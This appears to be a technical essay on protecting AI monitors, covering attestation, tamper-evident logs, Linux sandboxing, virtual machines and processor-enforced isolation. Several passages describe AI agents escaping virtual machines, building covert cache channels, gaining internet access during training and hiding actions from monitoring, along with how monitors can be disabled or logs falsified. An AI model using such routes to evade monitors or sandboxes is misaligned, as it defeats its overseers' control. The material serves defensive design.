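Hardware attestation uses a key inside a chip to sign evidence of which software the machine loaded. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) warns that evidence about only a few components can mislead. Software-based attestation is designed to work without such a key. A separate, trusted computer gives the suspect machine a task that the machine can finish on time only if its checking code is unmodified.

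*Pioneer*, a 2005 paper by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, describes the best-known design. A trusted computer sends a random number to the suspect machine, which runs a function that computes a checksum over the function's own instructions. The checksum depends on the random number, so the machine can't prepare it in advance. The trusted computer checks that the answer is correct and that it arrives within the expected time. If it does, the verified function computes a hash of the program of interest, such as a monitor, sends the hash back and starts the program.

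An adversary who has altered the function can still produce the right checksum, but needs extra instructions every time the function goes through its loop. Let $o$ be the number of extra processor cycles per loop, $n$ the number of loops and $c$ the processor's speed in cycles per second. The forgery then takes $no/c$ seconds longer than the genuine calculation. The adversary might also save a fixed amount of time $a$, for example by having a faster network connection than the trusted computer allows for. To catch the forgery, the delay has to exceed the saving:

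$$n > \frac{ca}{o}.$$

Seshadri and colleagues tested Pioneer on a 2.8 GHz processor. They estimated the adversary's largest possible saving at 0.2516 milliseconds and the smallest possible overhead at 0.6 cycles per loop, so the formula requires about 1.17 million loops. They used 2.5 million to leave a margin, which slowed the forgery by about half a millisecond. In tests from two places on a local network, the trusted computer caught every forgery but also rejected 5 of 60 genuine answers in one location. They also used Pioneer to protect a rootkit detector, which found all the publicly known rootkits for their version of Linux.

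These results depend on many assumptions. The trusted computer has to know the suspect machine's exact processor, clock speed and memory delay. The suspect machine must have a single processor that runs one thread at a time, and the adversary must not have altered its hardware or firmware. The machine must also be unable to contact a faster computer that would do the calculation for it. Seshadri and colleagues had no proof that their checksum code was the fastest possible, and any faster version would give an adversary time for the forgery. They acknowledged that Pioneer did not yet stop the attack Wurster and colleagues had described, but proposed ways to stop it.

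Gardner, Garera and Rubin, in *On the Difficulty of Validating Voting Machine Software with Software*, tried to adapt Pioneer so that a poll worker could check a voting machine with a clock. A person can't notice a half-millisecond delay, so they increased the number of loops from 2.5 million to 8.3 billion, which made their best forgery about three seconds slower than the genuine code. The check then took 31 uninterrupted minutes per machine before every election, and three seconds is only 0.16% of that time. They concluded that the method was impractical. They also argued that newer processors weaken it, because greater parallelism makes it harder to write checksum code that nobody can speed up.

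Other researchers criticised such checks. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, in *Conqueror*, pointed out that Pioneer did not account for a hypervisor-level adversary. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) demonstrated attacks on several related schemes for small embedded devices and argued that the schemes would be difficult to fix.

In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues built a timing-based attestation system for Windows and tested it on 31 identical office computers. It detected altered code across ten network links, even though the alteration slowed the checksum by an average of only 1.7%. The *AsiaCCS Attestation Tutorial* lists a restriction to "one-hop" networks among the method's limits, so this result is better than the tutorial would suggest. But Kovah and colleagues excluded adversaries who use the processor's virtualization features,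 and they thought researchers had paid too little attention to the gap between checking code and using it, when code that passed the check could be altered.

Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, call Pioneer and its relatives "largely heuristic" because nobody has proved how much work an adversary could hide. Their system uses a mathematical model to calculate the minimum time the check should take. It repeatedly scans a device's small, fast memory, which forces malicious code into slower memory and causes a delay. A separate microcontroller wired to the device measures the time. On a small Arm board, the system took about ten seconds to check 192 kilobytes and could detect a single malicious instruction.

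A server running an AI monitor falls far short of these conditions. It has many processor cores, and a customer who rents it may not know exactly what hardware it contains or be able to inspect the hypervisor underneath. Its network connection could let the adversary get help from a faster machine. Pioneer also requires the program it protects to be self-contained and to run with interrupts off, so that nothing can take over the processor. A brief kernel check can run this way, but a monitor that depends on large libraries, waits for network messages and runs for months cannot. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) similarly concludes that software-based schemes in general are cheap but rely on assumptions that may be hard to meet.

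### Forward-secure logs

A forward-secure log is meant to preserve what the monitor has already recorded if an adversary takes over the machine, whereas the methods above are meant to keep the monitor working. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes such a log for machines that only occasionally contact a trusted computer, such as electronic wallets that a bank inspects from time to time.

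The logger and the trusted computer start with a shared secret key, $K_1$. The logger uses $K_1$ to compute an authentication tag for entry 1, which nobody can forge without the key. It then replaces the key using a one-way hash function $H$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i).$$

After using $K_1$ for entry 1, the logger erases it and uses $K_2$ for entry 2, and so on. Each entry also contains a hash that depends on all the entries before it, so a valid tag on one entry authenticates the whole log up to that point. The trusted computer keeps $K_1$, so it can recompute every later key to check the log. The scheme also encrypts entry $i$ with a key derived from $K_i$, which keeps an intruder from reading old entries.

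Suppose an adversary takes control of the kernel just after the logger has finished entry 1,000 and updated its key. The adversary finds $K_{1001}$ in memory and can compute every later key from it, so they can forge entries from 1,001 onwards with valid tags. To alter entry 1,000, they would need $K_{1000}$, which the logger has erased and which they can't work out from $K_{1001}$. Entries 1 to 1,000 are therefore safe from undetected changes. If the adversary had arrived before the logger replaced $K_{1000}$, entry 1,000 would be exposed too. Older entries would also be exposed if a copy of an old key survived, for instance in a backup of the machine's memory.

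This could be very useful after an incident involving an AI agent. If the agent took control of the kernel through a series of tool calls, and the monitor accurately logged those calls as entries 980 to 1,000, the agent can't later rewrite the entries to make the calls look innocent.

An adversary who controls the machine can still delete earlier log entries. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent this, and that prevention would take a medium nobody can erase, such as a paper printout. Suppose the adversary removes entries 980 to 1,000 and then stops logging. The remaining 979 entries all have valid tags, so the file looks like a log that ended at entry 979. To detect the deletion, the trusted computer needs evidence that the log was longer, such as a message sent when it reached entry 995. Schneier and Kelsey's design provides some of this evidence. The logger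 registers each new log with the trusted computer, so an adversary can't delete the whole file and claim it never existed. The logger also ends each log with a closing entry, and the adversary can't forge one for position 980 without the key $K_{980}$. For a log that is still open, the trusted computer needs a recent record of its length, which is one reason to anchor logs outside the machine.

Investigators also can't tell from the log that the break came at entry 1,000, because the adversary's entries have valid tags too. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful attacker could record a fake attack hours after the real one, which would lead investigators to trust several hours of false entries. Kelsey later wrote, in a message that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Entry 500 might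 be intact but still false if the monitor received false data when writing it.

### The record of endpoint security software

Endpoint security software runs on a company's laptops and servers and looks for intruders, who often try to disable it. Its years of use are the closest thing to a field test of monitors on machines that an adversary may control.

In 2012, Kovah and colleagues judged that security tools had a poor record of protecting themselves. They observed that the tools relied overwhelmingly on access controls, such as file permissions and the separation between applications and the kernel, and that attackers had been finding ways around these for decades. Their judgement is historical and doesn't include a failure rate, but the defences Windows has since added follow the same approach.

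A security product on Windows can run as a protected process. The kernel then prevents ordinary programs from stopping the product or changing its memory, even when an administrator runs them, so an intruder with an administrator's account must also gain control of the kernel. One way to do that is through a driver, which is software that runs inside the kernel and that an administrator can install. Windows requires drivers to carry a trusted signature, but some properly signed drivers have flaws that give an intruder the kernel's authority, and intruders have used them to shut down security products. Microsoft therefore maintains a blocklist of drivers that Windows should not load. The list can include only drivers with known flaws, and blocking a driver may stop some users' hardware from working.

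Many security products also run partly in the kernel, where they can monitor more activity and are harder for ordinary programs to disable. But a fault in a product that runs there can crash the whole machine. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Microsoft has since worked with security companies on ways to run their products outside the kernel, and in 2025 it announced a preview for some of those companies.

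The main benefit of that move is reliability, since a faulty product outside the kernel is much less likely to crash the whole machine. It also removes some code from the trusted computing base, along with some flaws that an attacker could exploit. However, the security product then depends on Microsoft's kernel for information about the machine, just as the monitor on the example server depends on that server's kernel. The product loses little protection against an attacker who already controls the kernel, because software inside the kernel cannot reliably defend itself against an attacker with the same privileges.

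AI monitors and security products are most alike in mechanism. Both try to restrict an adversary who may gain more authority over the machine than they have. Running an AI monitor as a protected process would help it in the same way that it helps a security product, by stopping an agent with an administrator's account from simply killing the monitor.

Experience with endpoint security software is a much weaker guide to how often AI monitors will fail. Intruders choose to attack a company and often bring tools made for disabling its security products, whereas many AI agents will never try to disable anything. The company also decides from the start what an agent can do, which it can't do with an intruder. It can run the agent without an administrator's account and send every tool call through the monitor before the call runs. Endpoint software has to pick out an intruder's actions from everything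 else that people and programs do on the machine, and it often sees them only after they have begun.

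## The case for hardening the software boundary

Engineers who want to harden the software boundary generally accept that a monitor cannot withstand a compromise of the kernel it runs on, so they aim to stop the agent from gaining control of that kernel. A company chooses an agent's account, files and network connections before the agent starts, so it can put the monitor outside the agent's process and make the monitor the agent's only route to anything valuable.

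Hardening the software boundary is inexpensive and works on existing hardware, because Linux already contains most of the necessary mechanisms. A monitor on the same machine can also read events in plain form, such as the text of a tool call or the name of a file, whereas a device on the network cable may receive only encrypted traffic. Hardening also removes the most common weakness in today's agents, a guardrail that runs inside the agent's own process.

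### Guardrails inside the agent's process

Many guardrails are libraries, ready-made code that a program loads into its own process. Son (2026) points out in *Governed MCP* that such a library shares the agent's memory and privileges, and that the agent's own program decides whether to call it. An agent that can run code in that process can skip the check or overrule it. Stricter rules in the library don't help, because page tables separate processes from each other but not two pieces of code in the same process.

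*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer and can install add-ons written by strangers. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which they considered more tightly controlled.

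*Ring-0 by Default* checks AI agents for counterparts to 116 protections and other mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 worked as they do in an operating system, 40 existed in a weaker or altered form or were new, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing ones were protections, including separate privilege levels, resource limits and tamper-proof records.

Documentation often couldn't show whether code enforced a boundary or the prompt merely asked the model to respect it. The researchers therefore ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. Sixteen behaved as the analysis had predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two turned out to be weak rather than missing. Access checks belonged to individual tools, so an agent could sometimes use one tool to do what another had blocked. A task could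 also keep running after the agent reported that it had stopped. The researchers tested whether each boundary held, not how often an attack would succeed, so their counts are not failure rates.

### A supervisor, system-call filters and file rules

The simplest fix is to run the monitor as a separate supervisor process, as on the example server. If the monitor runs under a different user account from the agent, the kernel's account rules also prevent the agent from stopping it.

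The agent also has to depend on the supervisor. If the agent holds the password to the company's email account, it can send email without asking anyone. In a better design, the supervisor holds the password and the agent can only submit requests. When the agent on the example server asks to email the customer database, the monitor scores the request at 0.93, so the supervisor doesn't send the email.

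The kernel then has to close the agent's other routes. According to the technology news site The Stack, Linux namespaces hide other processes, files and networks from a program, and control groups limit its memory and processor time. A container is a group of ordinary processes running under such restrictions.

Another Linux mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls. A supervisor installs a short filter program before the agent starts, and the kernel runs it every time the agent makes a system call. The filter checks the call's number and the numeric values of its arguments, then determines whether the kernel proceeds. The agent can't remove the filter, and every program the agent starts inherits it. For instance, a coding agent has no reason to load drivers into the kernel, so the filter can refuse all such requests. Refusing a system call also keeps the agent from reaching some kernel code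 and exploiting any flaws in it.

Seccomp filters can't check file names, because a program that asks to open a file passes only the memory address where the name is stored, and the filter can't read that memory. Landlock, added to Linux in 2021, can restrict file access. It lets a process permanently give up access to everything outside certain directories, for itself and all the programs it later starts. If the supervisor uses Landlock to let the agent read a project folder and write only to an output folder, the kernel will refuse a change to the monitor's policy file whether the request comes from the agent's file tool, a command shell or a program the agent has just written. This corrects the weakness *Ring-0 by Default* found in checks built into individual tools.

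### OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source program released in 2026, combines these mechanisms for AI agents. It puts an existing agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can work without reaching the rest of the machine. Pirch and colleagues call this design a "wrapper" and say it is used because adding security to a finished agent is difficult and error-prone, but people want to keep the agent's features. Their example is NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell.

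An administrator writes a policy covering files, processes, network connections and requests to language models. OpenShell enforces the file rules with Landlock and the process rules with seccomp, and locks both when the sandbox starts. The administrator can change the other rules while the agent works, for example to approve a new website.

All network traffic from the sandbox has to pass through a proxy, a program that relays connections and runs outside the agent's control. The proxy checks which program is connecting and where to. It can also check the type of a web request, so a policy can let the agent read from a code-hosting site but not post there. For requests to a language model, OpenShell removes any credentials the agent supplied and adds the real ones, which the agent never sees.

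If the agent on the example server tried to send the customer database to an unknown address, the proxy would refuse the connection because no rule permits that destination. The agent couldn't add a rule, because the policy lies outside the sandbox. But the proxy checks only destinations and request types. If the policy allowed posting to a partner company's site, the agent could send the database there unless a separate classifier recognised it.

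The sandbox and the proxy usually run under the same kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel could switch off every rule. Airlock and NVIDIA's Sentry are meant to remove this dependence on the kernel, Airlock through isolation by the processor and Sentry through separate hardware.

### Putting the check inside the kernel

Son's Governed MCP moves the tool-call filter from a supervisor process into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system that Son also wrote. It is named after the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for how an agent requests a tool and supplies its inputs. Agents run as WebAssembly, a form of program code that cannot address memory outside its sandbox, and can reach tools only through functions that the kernel provides. The kernel runs six checks on each tool call.

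| Check | What it tests | Average time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether the request matches the tool's declared inputs | 0.10 |
| Trust tier | Whether this class of agent may use the tool | 1.15 |
| Rate limit | Whether the agent is making too many calls | 0.02 |
| Pattern filter | Whether the text contains known signs of manipulation | 7.50 |
| Language model | Whether the call looks safe or dangerous | 358,000 |
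| Policy rules | Whether the call breaks any of twelve fixed principles | 1.83 |

To judge what a tool call means, the kernel gives it to the language model, compares the scores the model assigns to "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the next word, and blocks the call if "Dangerous" scores higher. The model doesn't have to write an answer. This check took 358 milliseconds with one small model, and 332 and 556 milliseconds with two others. Son found it between 2.4 and 3.4 times faster than Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. It still takes about 30,000 times as long as everything else together, including the log entry, so fixed rules add almost no delay.

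Son tested what that third of a second buys with 101 requests, of which 37 were dangerous and 64 harmless. The measure was the F1 score, which counts both kinds of mistake:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of dangerous calls blocked, $FP$ the number of harmless calls blocked, and $FN$ the number of dangerous calls allowed. A perfect filter scores 1. The full system scored 0.789, and its rules alone, without the language model, scored 0.357. For example, a filter that blocked 9 harmless calls would score 0.789 if it also blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous calls, and 0.357 if it blocked only 10 of them.

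Son also listed 59 paths by which programs could reach the rest of the system. Of these, 53 either went through the gateway or led to nothing it protects. The other six were system calls that reached protected resources without going through it. Agents in the WebAssembly sandbox cannot make those calls directly, so the gap concerns programs that run outside the sandbox. Son disclosed the gap in a revision that withdrew an earlier claim of complete coverage of 123 paths.

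The design fails closed, so the kernel denies every tool call if the language model is unavailable. It also meets Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement better than a library does, because the agent cannot write to kernel memory. But Son excludes attacks on the kernel from the threat model, and the kernel has about 194,000 lines of code. A line usually becomes several machine instructions, so this kernel is probably larger than the operating system that Anderson judged too big to analyse completely. A kernel monitor also carries the same risk as a security product that runs in the kernel, since a flaw in the code that searches hostile text for suspicious patterns could expose the whole machine. One person wrote and tested the system, so the results are best taken as evidence that kernel-level checks are feasible.

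### Virtual machines

All processes on a machine, including those inside containers, share its kernel. Google's gVisor reduces the kernel's exposure by handling many system calls itself before they reach the real kernel, though The Stack notes that an attacker might compromise gVisor first and then the kernel behind it. OpenAI chose microVMs for its sandboxes, which means each sandbox runs in a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, called the guest kernel.

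The hypervisor confines a guest kernel with a further set of page tables. Let $G$ be the guest kernel's page table, which turns a program's virtual page into what the guest believes is a physical frame. Let $H$ be the hypervisor's second-stage page table, which turns that supposed frame into a real one. The processor applies both:

$$\text{real frame} = H(G(\text{virtual page})).$$

Suppose memory is divided into 4,096-byte pages and a program in the virtual machine uses address 20,488, which is 8 bytes into page 5. The guest kernel maps page 5 to frame 300, and the hypervisor maps frame 300 to real frame 9,000, so the data is at 9,000 × 4,096 + 8 = 36,864,008. If the monitor runs outside the virtual machine and keeps its 0.8 threshold in real frame 12,000, the hypervisor never maps any of the guest's frames to that one. A compromised guest kernel can then change its own mapping however it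 likes and still have no address that leads to the threshold. The hypervisor needs similar tables for devices that write to memory directly.

An agent could therefore take complete control of its own operating system without gaining any authority over the monitor. To get further, it would have to exploit a flaw in the software that still connects the virtual machine to its host.

| Where the monitor runs | What keeps the agent out | What the agent would have to find |
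|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Nothing | Nothing |
| In a separate process | The kernel's page tables and account rules | A kernel flaw or a configuration mistake |
| In a separate process, with seccomp and Landlock on the agent | The same, with less of the kernel exposed | A flaw in the part of the kernel it can still reach |
| In the kernel | The processor's privilege levels | A flaw in the kernel, which now includes the monitor |
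| Outside the agent's virtual machine | Second-stage page tables | A flaw in the hypervisor, its virtual devices or the host kernel |

### Introspection and the semantic gap

A monitor outside the virtual machine is safer, but it no longer gets reports of opened files and started processes from a kernel it trusts. Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum addressed this trade-off in 2003, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. Running an intrusion detector on the network instead of on the computer made it much harder to disable but gave it far less information about the computer's activity. Garfinkel and Rosenblum put the detector beside the hypervisor, where it could read the virtual machine's memory and registers from outside, and called the technique virtual machine introspection.

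Monitoring a guest from the hypervisor is difficult because the guest's memory appears there as raw bytes. Eight bytes at some address might be the length of a file, a clock reading or part of an email. The difference between raw memory and the events a monitor needs to identify is called the semantic gap. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, bridged it with a library that encoded how the guest's version of Linux arranged its records. To list the running processes, the library found the record of one process, read its name and number from known positions, and followed a pointer to the next. If a kernel update moves the name by 16 bytes, the library will read the wrong data until somebody gives it the new layout.

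One of Livewire's checks, a "lie detector", requested the guest operating system's process list in the ordinary way, compared it with the records found in memory, and raised an alarm if they differed. This catches the adversary from the earlier section who makes a stopped monitor appear in the process list, provided the adversary falsifies only the list.

An adversary who controls the guest kernel can falsify the records too, since a compromised kernel can keep its real records somewhere other than where the library looks. The hypervisor can therefore read the memory correctly and still misinterpret it. Some facts are harder to fake because the processor depends on them. A process can't run without a page table, for example, so a page table in active use that belongs to no listed process suggests that the kernel is hiding a process. Such facts show that something is running but reveal little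 about what it's doing.

Developers can avoid part of this problem with AI agents, because the language model often runs on a different machine from the code it writes. OpenAI describes the sandboxes it uses for some training and evaluation as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute a model's actions. A monitor placed between the model and the sandbox can read each tool call before it reaches the guest kernel, so a compromised guest can't replace the call with a harmless one. The call arrives as text, so the monitor can read it without introspection. The monitor still needs introspection, or something like it, to learn what a program does once it is running in the sandbox, and the guest kernel can still falsify the results it sends back.

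In 2025, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor for AI models that may be actively malicious. They worry that a capable model could study the hypervisor and the hardware beneath it, and use what it learns to escape later. Guillotine therefore runs the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores that don't share memory or caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. The hypervisor can inspect the model's memory and handles all its connections to the outside, but the model cannot observe the hypervisor. Guillotine also adds physical fail-safes, such as equipment that disconnects the network cables or, in the extreme case, floods the data centre.

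Mickens and colleagues presented a proposal, with no finished system to test. It would also require specially designed processors, so it gives up one of the main advantages of hardening, that companies can do it on their existing machines.

### Tests of containers and virtual machines

Whether an agent escapes depends on two things. Let $q$ be the probability that the sandbox has a flaw the agent can reach, and $s$ the probability that the agent finds and uses the flaw if there is one. Then

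$$P(\text{escape}) = q\,s.$$

For years, sandbox designers could assume a low $s$, because escaping from a virtual machine took rare skill and a lot of time. Three tests from 2026 suggest that this assumption is no longer safe.

Marchand and colleagues built a benchmark that measures $s$ for containers. A model gets a command line inside a container and has to read a file outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which protects the researchers' computers if the model succeeds. Each task contains a planted weakness, such as a configuration mistake, an excessive privilege or a known kind of flaw in the kernel or the container software. Frontier models could find and exploit such weaknesses. Because the researchers put the flaws there, the benchmark can't measure how often a well-maintained container has one.

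In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) tested whether an agent could escape an unmodified virtual machine of the kind he would normally use as a sandbox. Dinaburg works at the security company Trail of Bits and had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. He ran the virtual machine on his own Linux computer, told the agent to break out and read a file on the host, and updated the software after each success. By his count the agent escaped three times, at first through flaws that were already public or not yet fixed in his version of Linux, and finally through unreported ones. He concluded that nobody can now assume that "a mere VM will contain a sufficiently advanced AI agent".

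The conditions favoured the agent in some respects. It ran for about 12 hours at a stretch with little supervision, could look up code and research papers, and had explicit instructions to escape. Dinaburg started it outside the virtual machine, which he acknowledged could allow cheating, and checked for that afterwards. He was running an old release of Linux with some processor protections turned off. One of the three attempts crashed the host without reading the file, and he counted it because he had no doubt a little more work would have fixed it. Still, many developers have computers much like his, and fully updating the machine did not stop the agent. A single test on one computer can't show how often agents would escape, but it refutes the assumption that current models are incapable of it.

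*Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, 23 October 2026) describes a much larger test that OpenAI ran on its own training environment. The test followed an incident on 20 September in which a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration mistake. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), and a person cancelled it about two and a half hours later. The link between the alarm and the stop command failed, although nobody had compromised a kernel.

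OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between sandboxes. They found previously unknown flaws in the virtual machines, the network restrictions, and the logging and monitoring services. They also found ways to pass information between virtual machines through shared hardware.

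These agents were told to find flaws, and some had the source code and technical documents to help them. DIGIT adds that most of the communication channels were slow and would be hard to exploit. The results are therefore better evidence about $q$ than about what a model would do during ordinary training, and the evidence about $q$ is discouraging. OpenAI had a strong reason to secure this environment and had already put its agents in microVMs, which have a smaller interface than Dinaburg's virtual machine.

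Some of the tests assumed that the inner defences had failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), the agent in these tests started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host, and the tests examined whether it could still reach the internet. OpenAI evidently thought a compromised host was likely enough to plan for.

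OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access. Agents now practise browsing in what the company calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Diario TI reports that the environment still has some outside connections because the staff who run and monitor the experiments need them. Removing internet access makes an escape less damaging, since an agent that gets out of its virtual machine is then on a network with few outside connections.

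METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, separately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told both organisations that it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

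### Shrinking the interface and patching faster

Supporters of hardening reply that these tests found particular flaws in particular software, and that engineers can lower $q$, for example by giving the virtual machine fewer devices. A traditional virtual machine imitates the parts of a whole computer, including some that few people still use. Each imitation is a program on the host that processes data from the guest. Amazon's Firecracker, which runs microVMs, provides little more than a disk, a network card and a text console. It has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, the program Dinaburg used, has more than a million.

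The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU with only the features he needed before the last of his three tests, but the agent still escaped. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment in tests with GPT-5.6-Cyber, but vulnerabilities remained. Although Firecracker itself is small, it relies on the host's very large Linux kernel to run its virtual machines.

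Faster patching helps with flaws that are already public. Suppose $\lambda$ serious flaws become public each year, at random times, and each stays open on a company's servers for $d$ years until the company installs the fix. The share of the year in which at least one is open is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda d}.$$

With six flaws a year and 30 days to fix each one, the servers are exposed 39% of the time. Cutting the delay to three days reduces that to about 5%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why patching speed matters more as agents get better at exploiting public flaws.

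Companies can't always install a fix when one exists. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but released no new version at the time. Anyone using the released version stayed exposed for months. One of the gaps in Dinaburg's test also originated in a correction that nobody had labelled as a security fix. An agent that reads a project's source code history can find such corrections before the software's users hear about them.

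### Searching for flaws with AI

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws that nobody has reported. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models", so that defences could improve along with the models they contain. Training guidelines that OpenAI published in September recommend repeatedly attacking one's own sandboxes with versions of the model still in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm.

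Defenders have several advantages over an agent trying to escape its sandbox. They have the source code and the configuration, can search for flaws before the agent starts work, and can fix a flaw for everyone at once. After tests of its training environment, OpenAI worked with the maintainers of three open-source projects, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, so the fixes also help people who never ran a test. The agent has to work inside the sandbox, possibly without internet access, and may set off an alarm.

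But the agent needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. A search that finds many flaws doesn't show how many are left, and new versions of the software introduce more. If the company suspects a model of wanting to escape, it also can't trust that model to report every flaw it finds. OpenAI doesn't claim that its search has settled the matter, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxing alongside alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block actions.

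### Verified kernels

Mathematical proof could in principle end the search for flaws in the part of the system it covers. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small general-purpose kernel, meets its specification. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof took about 20 person-years.

The kernel is so small because it manages memory, scheduling and messages between processes but leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary processes, which it isolates from one another. A company could run the agent on its own copy of Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, and run the monitor in a separate compartment. If the agent took over its copy of Linux, it would still have to get past the verified kernel to reach the monitor's memory. This design comes much closer to Anderson's reference monitor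 than any of those above.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the machine and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled program directly. It also proved that the specification keeps compartments separate if they are configured correctly. But if the configuration lets the agent's compartment write to the monitor's, the kernel will allow those writes.

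The proof also doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel. The software that imitates devices for the virtual machine could still have flaws, though a compromise there should stay in its own compartment. The monitor has to read text written by the agent, usually using large libraries and a language model that nobody knows how to verify. The proof covers what the kernel computes but not how long each step takes, so two agents could still exchange information through the timing of shared hardware, as OpenAI's did.

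## The case for processor-enforced isolation

A monitor behind a hardened software boundary still depends on the kernel and hypervisor beneath it. A trusted execution environment removes both from the monitor's trusted computing base. The processor prevents them from reading the monitor's memory or changing it unnoticed, and it can sign a record of the software loaded there. A regulator could then rely on a monitor on a company's own servers, and a developer could rely on one in a rented data centre.

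People who rely on such a monitor still have to trust the processor's manufacturer. They also need the processor to work as designed, which has not always happened. For example, *RMPocalypse* (2025) reports an attack on every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP, AMD's current version of this protection.

### Encrypted memory and ownership checks

Intel's processor-enforced isolation for whole virtual machines is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes its design from public documents and source code. When the hypervisor sets up a protected virtual machine, the processor generates a random encryption key for it and never reveals the key to software. Data stays unencrypted inside the processor, but the memory controller encrypts it on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back.

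Encryption hides the monitor's memory, but a hostile hypervisor could still overwrite the encrypted data or replace it with an old copy. AMD's first Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) processors protected only the secrecy of memory. A second version also protected the contents of the processor's registers, and SEV-SNP then added protection against corrupted, replayed and moved memory.

TDX detects changes with an ownership bit for every 64 bytes of memory. Suppose the monitor's 0.8 threshold is again at physical address 1,228,808, this time inside a TDX virtual machine. The 64-byte line that contains it starts at 1,228,800, and its ownership bit is 1. If the host's kernel reads the line, it gets zeros. If it writes 1.1 over the threshold, the write succeeds but also sets the bit to 0. When the monitor next reads its threshold, the memory controller finds the wrong bit and marks the line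 as poisoned, and Intel's management software can then shut the virtual machine down permanently. The change stops the monitor before it compares any score with 1.1, whereas on an ordinary server the same change defeated the monitor without being detected.

Someone who can write directly to the memory chips could also set the ownership bit. TDX therefore has an optional mode that stores a 28-bit authentication code with each line. A random guess would succeed about once in $2^{28}$ (268 million) attempts, and a wrong guess poisons the line. But according to Cheng and colleagues, TDX has no defence against a physical attack that restores an old copy of a memory region, since the old code would match the old data.

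A hostile hypervisor might also change which memory the monitor gets, without altering the data itself. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor controls the second-stage page tables, so it could replace the frame holding the threshold with a different one. TDX gives control of a protected machine's private page tables to the TDX module, an Intel-signed program that runs in its own processor mode. The hypervisor can request a new page, but the module checks that no other protected machine is using the frame, and the virtual machine must accept the page before using it.

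### Measured launch

The hypervisor still loads the virtual machine's software, so it could load a monitor with a threshold of 1.1, and the processor would protect that monitor in the same way. The processor therefore has to record what the hypervisor loaded.

As the hypervisor adds each page of initial memory, it has the TDX module hash the page's address and contents into a measurement register. The module hashes the contents of a 4,096-byte page in 16 blocks of 256 bytes. The hypervisor then closes the register so that nothing can change it. These first pages contain the virtual machine's firmware, which measures the kernel before starting it. The kernel can measure applications in the same way.

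The later measurements go into four runtime registers, which start at zero. Software can't set them to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, v).$$

Here $v$ is the new measurement, $\|$ joins two values end to end, and $H$ is the hash function SHA-384. If the firmware measures the approved kernel $k$ and then its startup settings $p$, the register ends at $H(H(0 \,\|\, k) \,\|\, p)$. An altered kernel would give a different value after the first step. To reach the expected final value, an adversary would then have to find an input that hashes to it, which is infeasible.

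### Attestation with a fresh challenge

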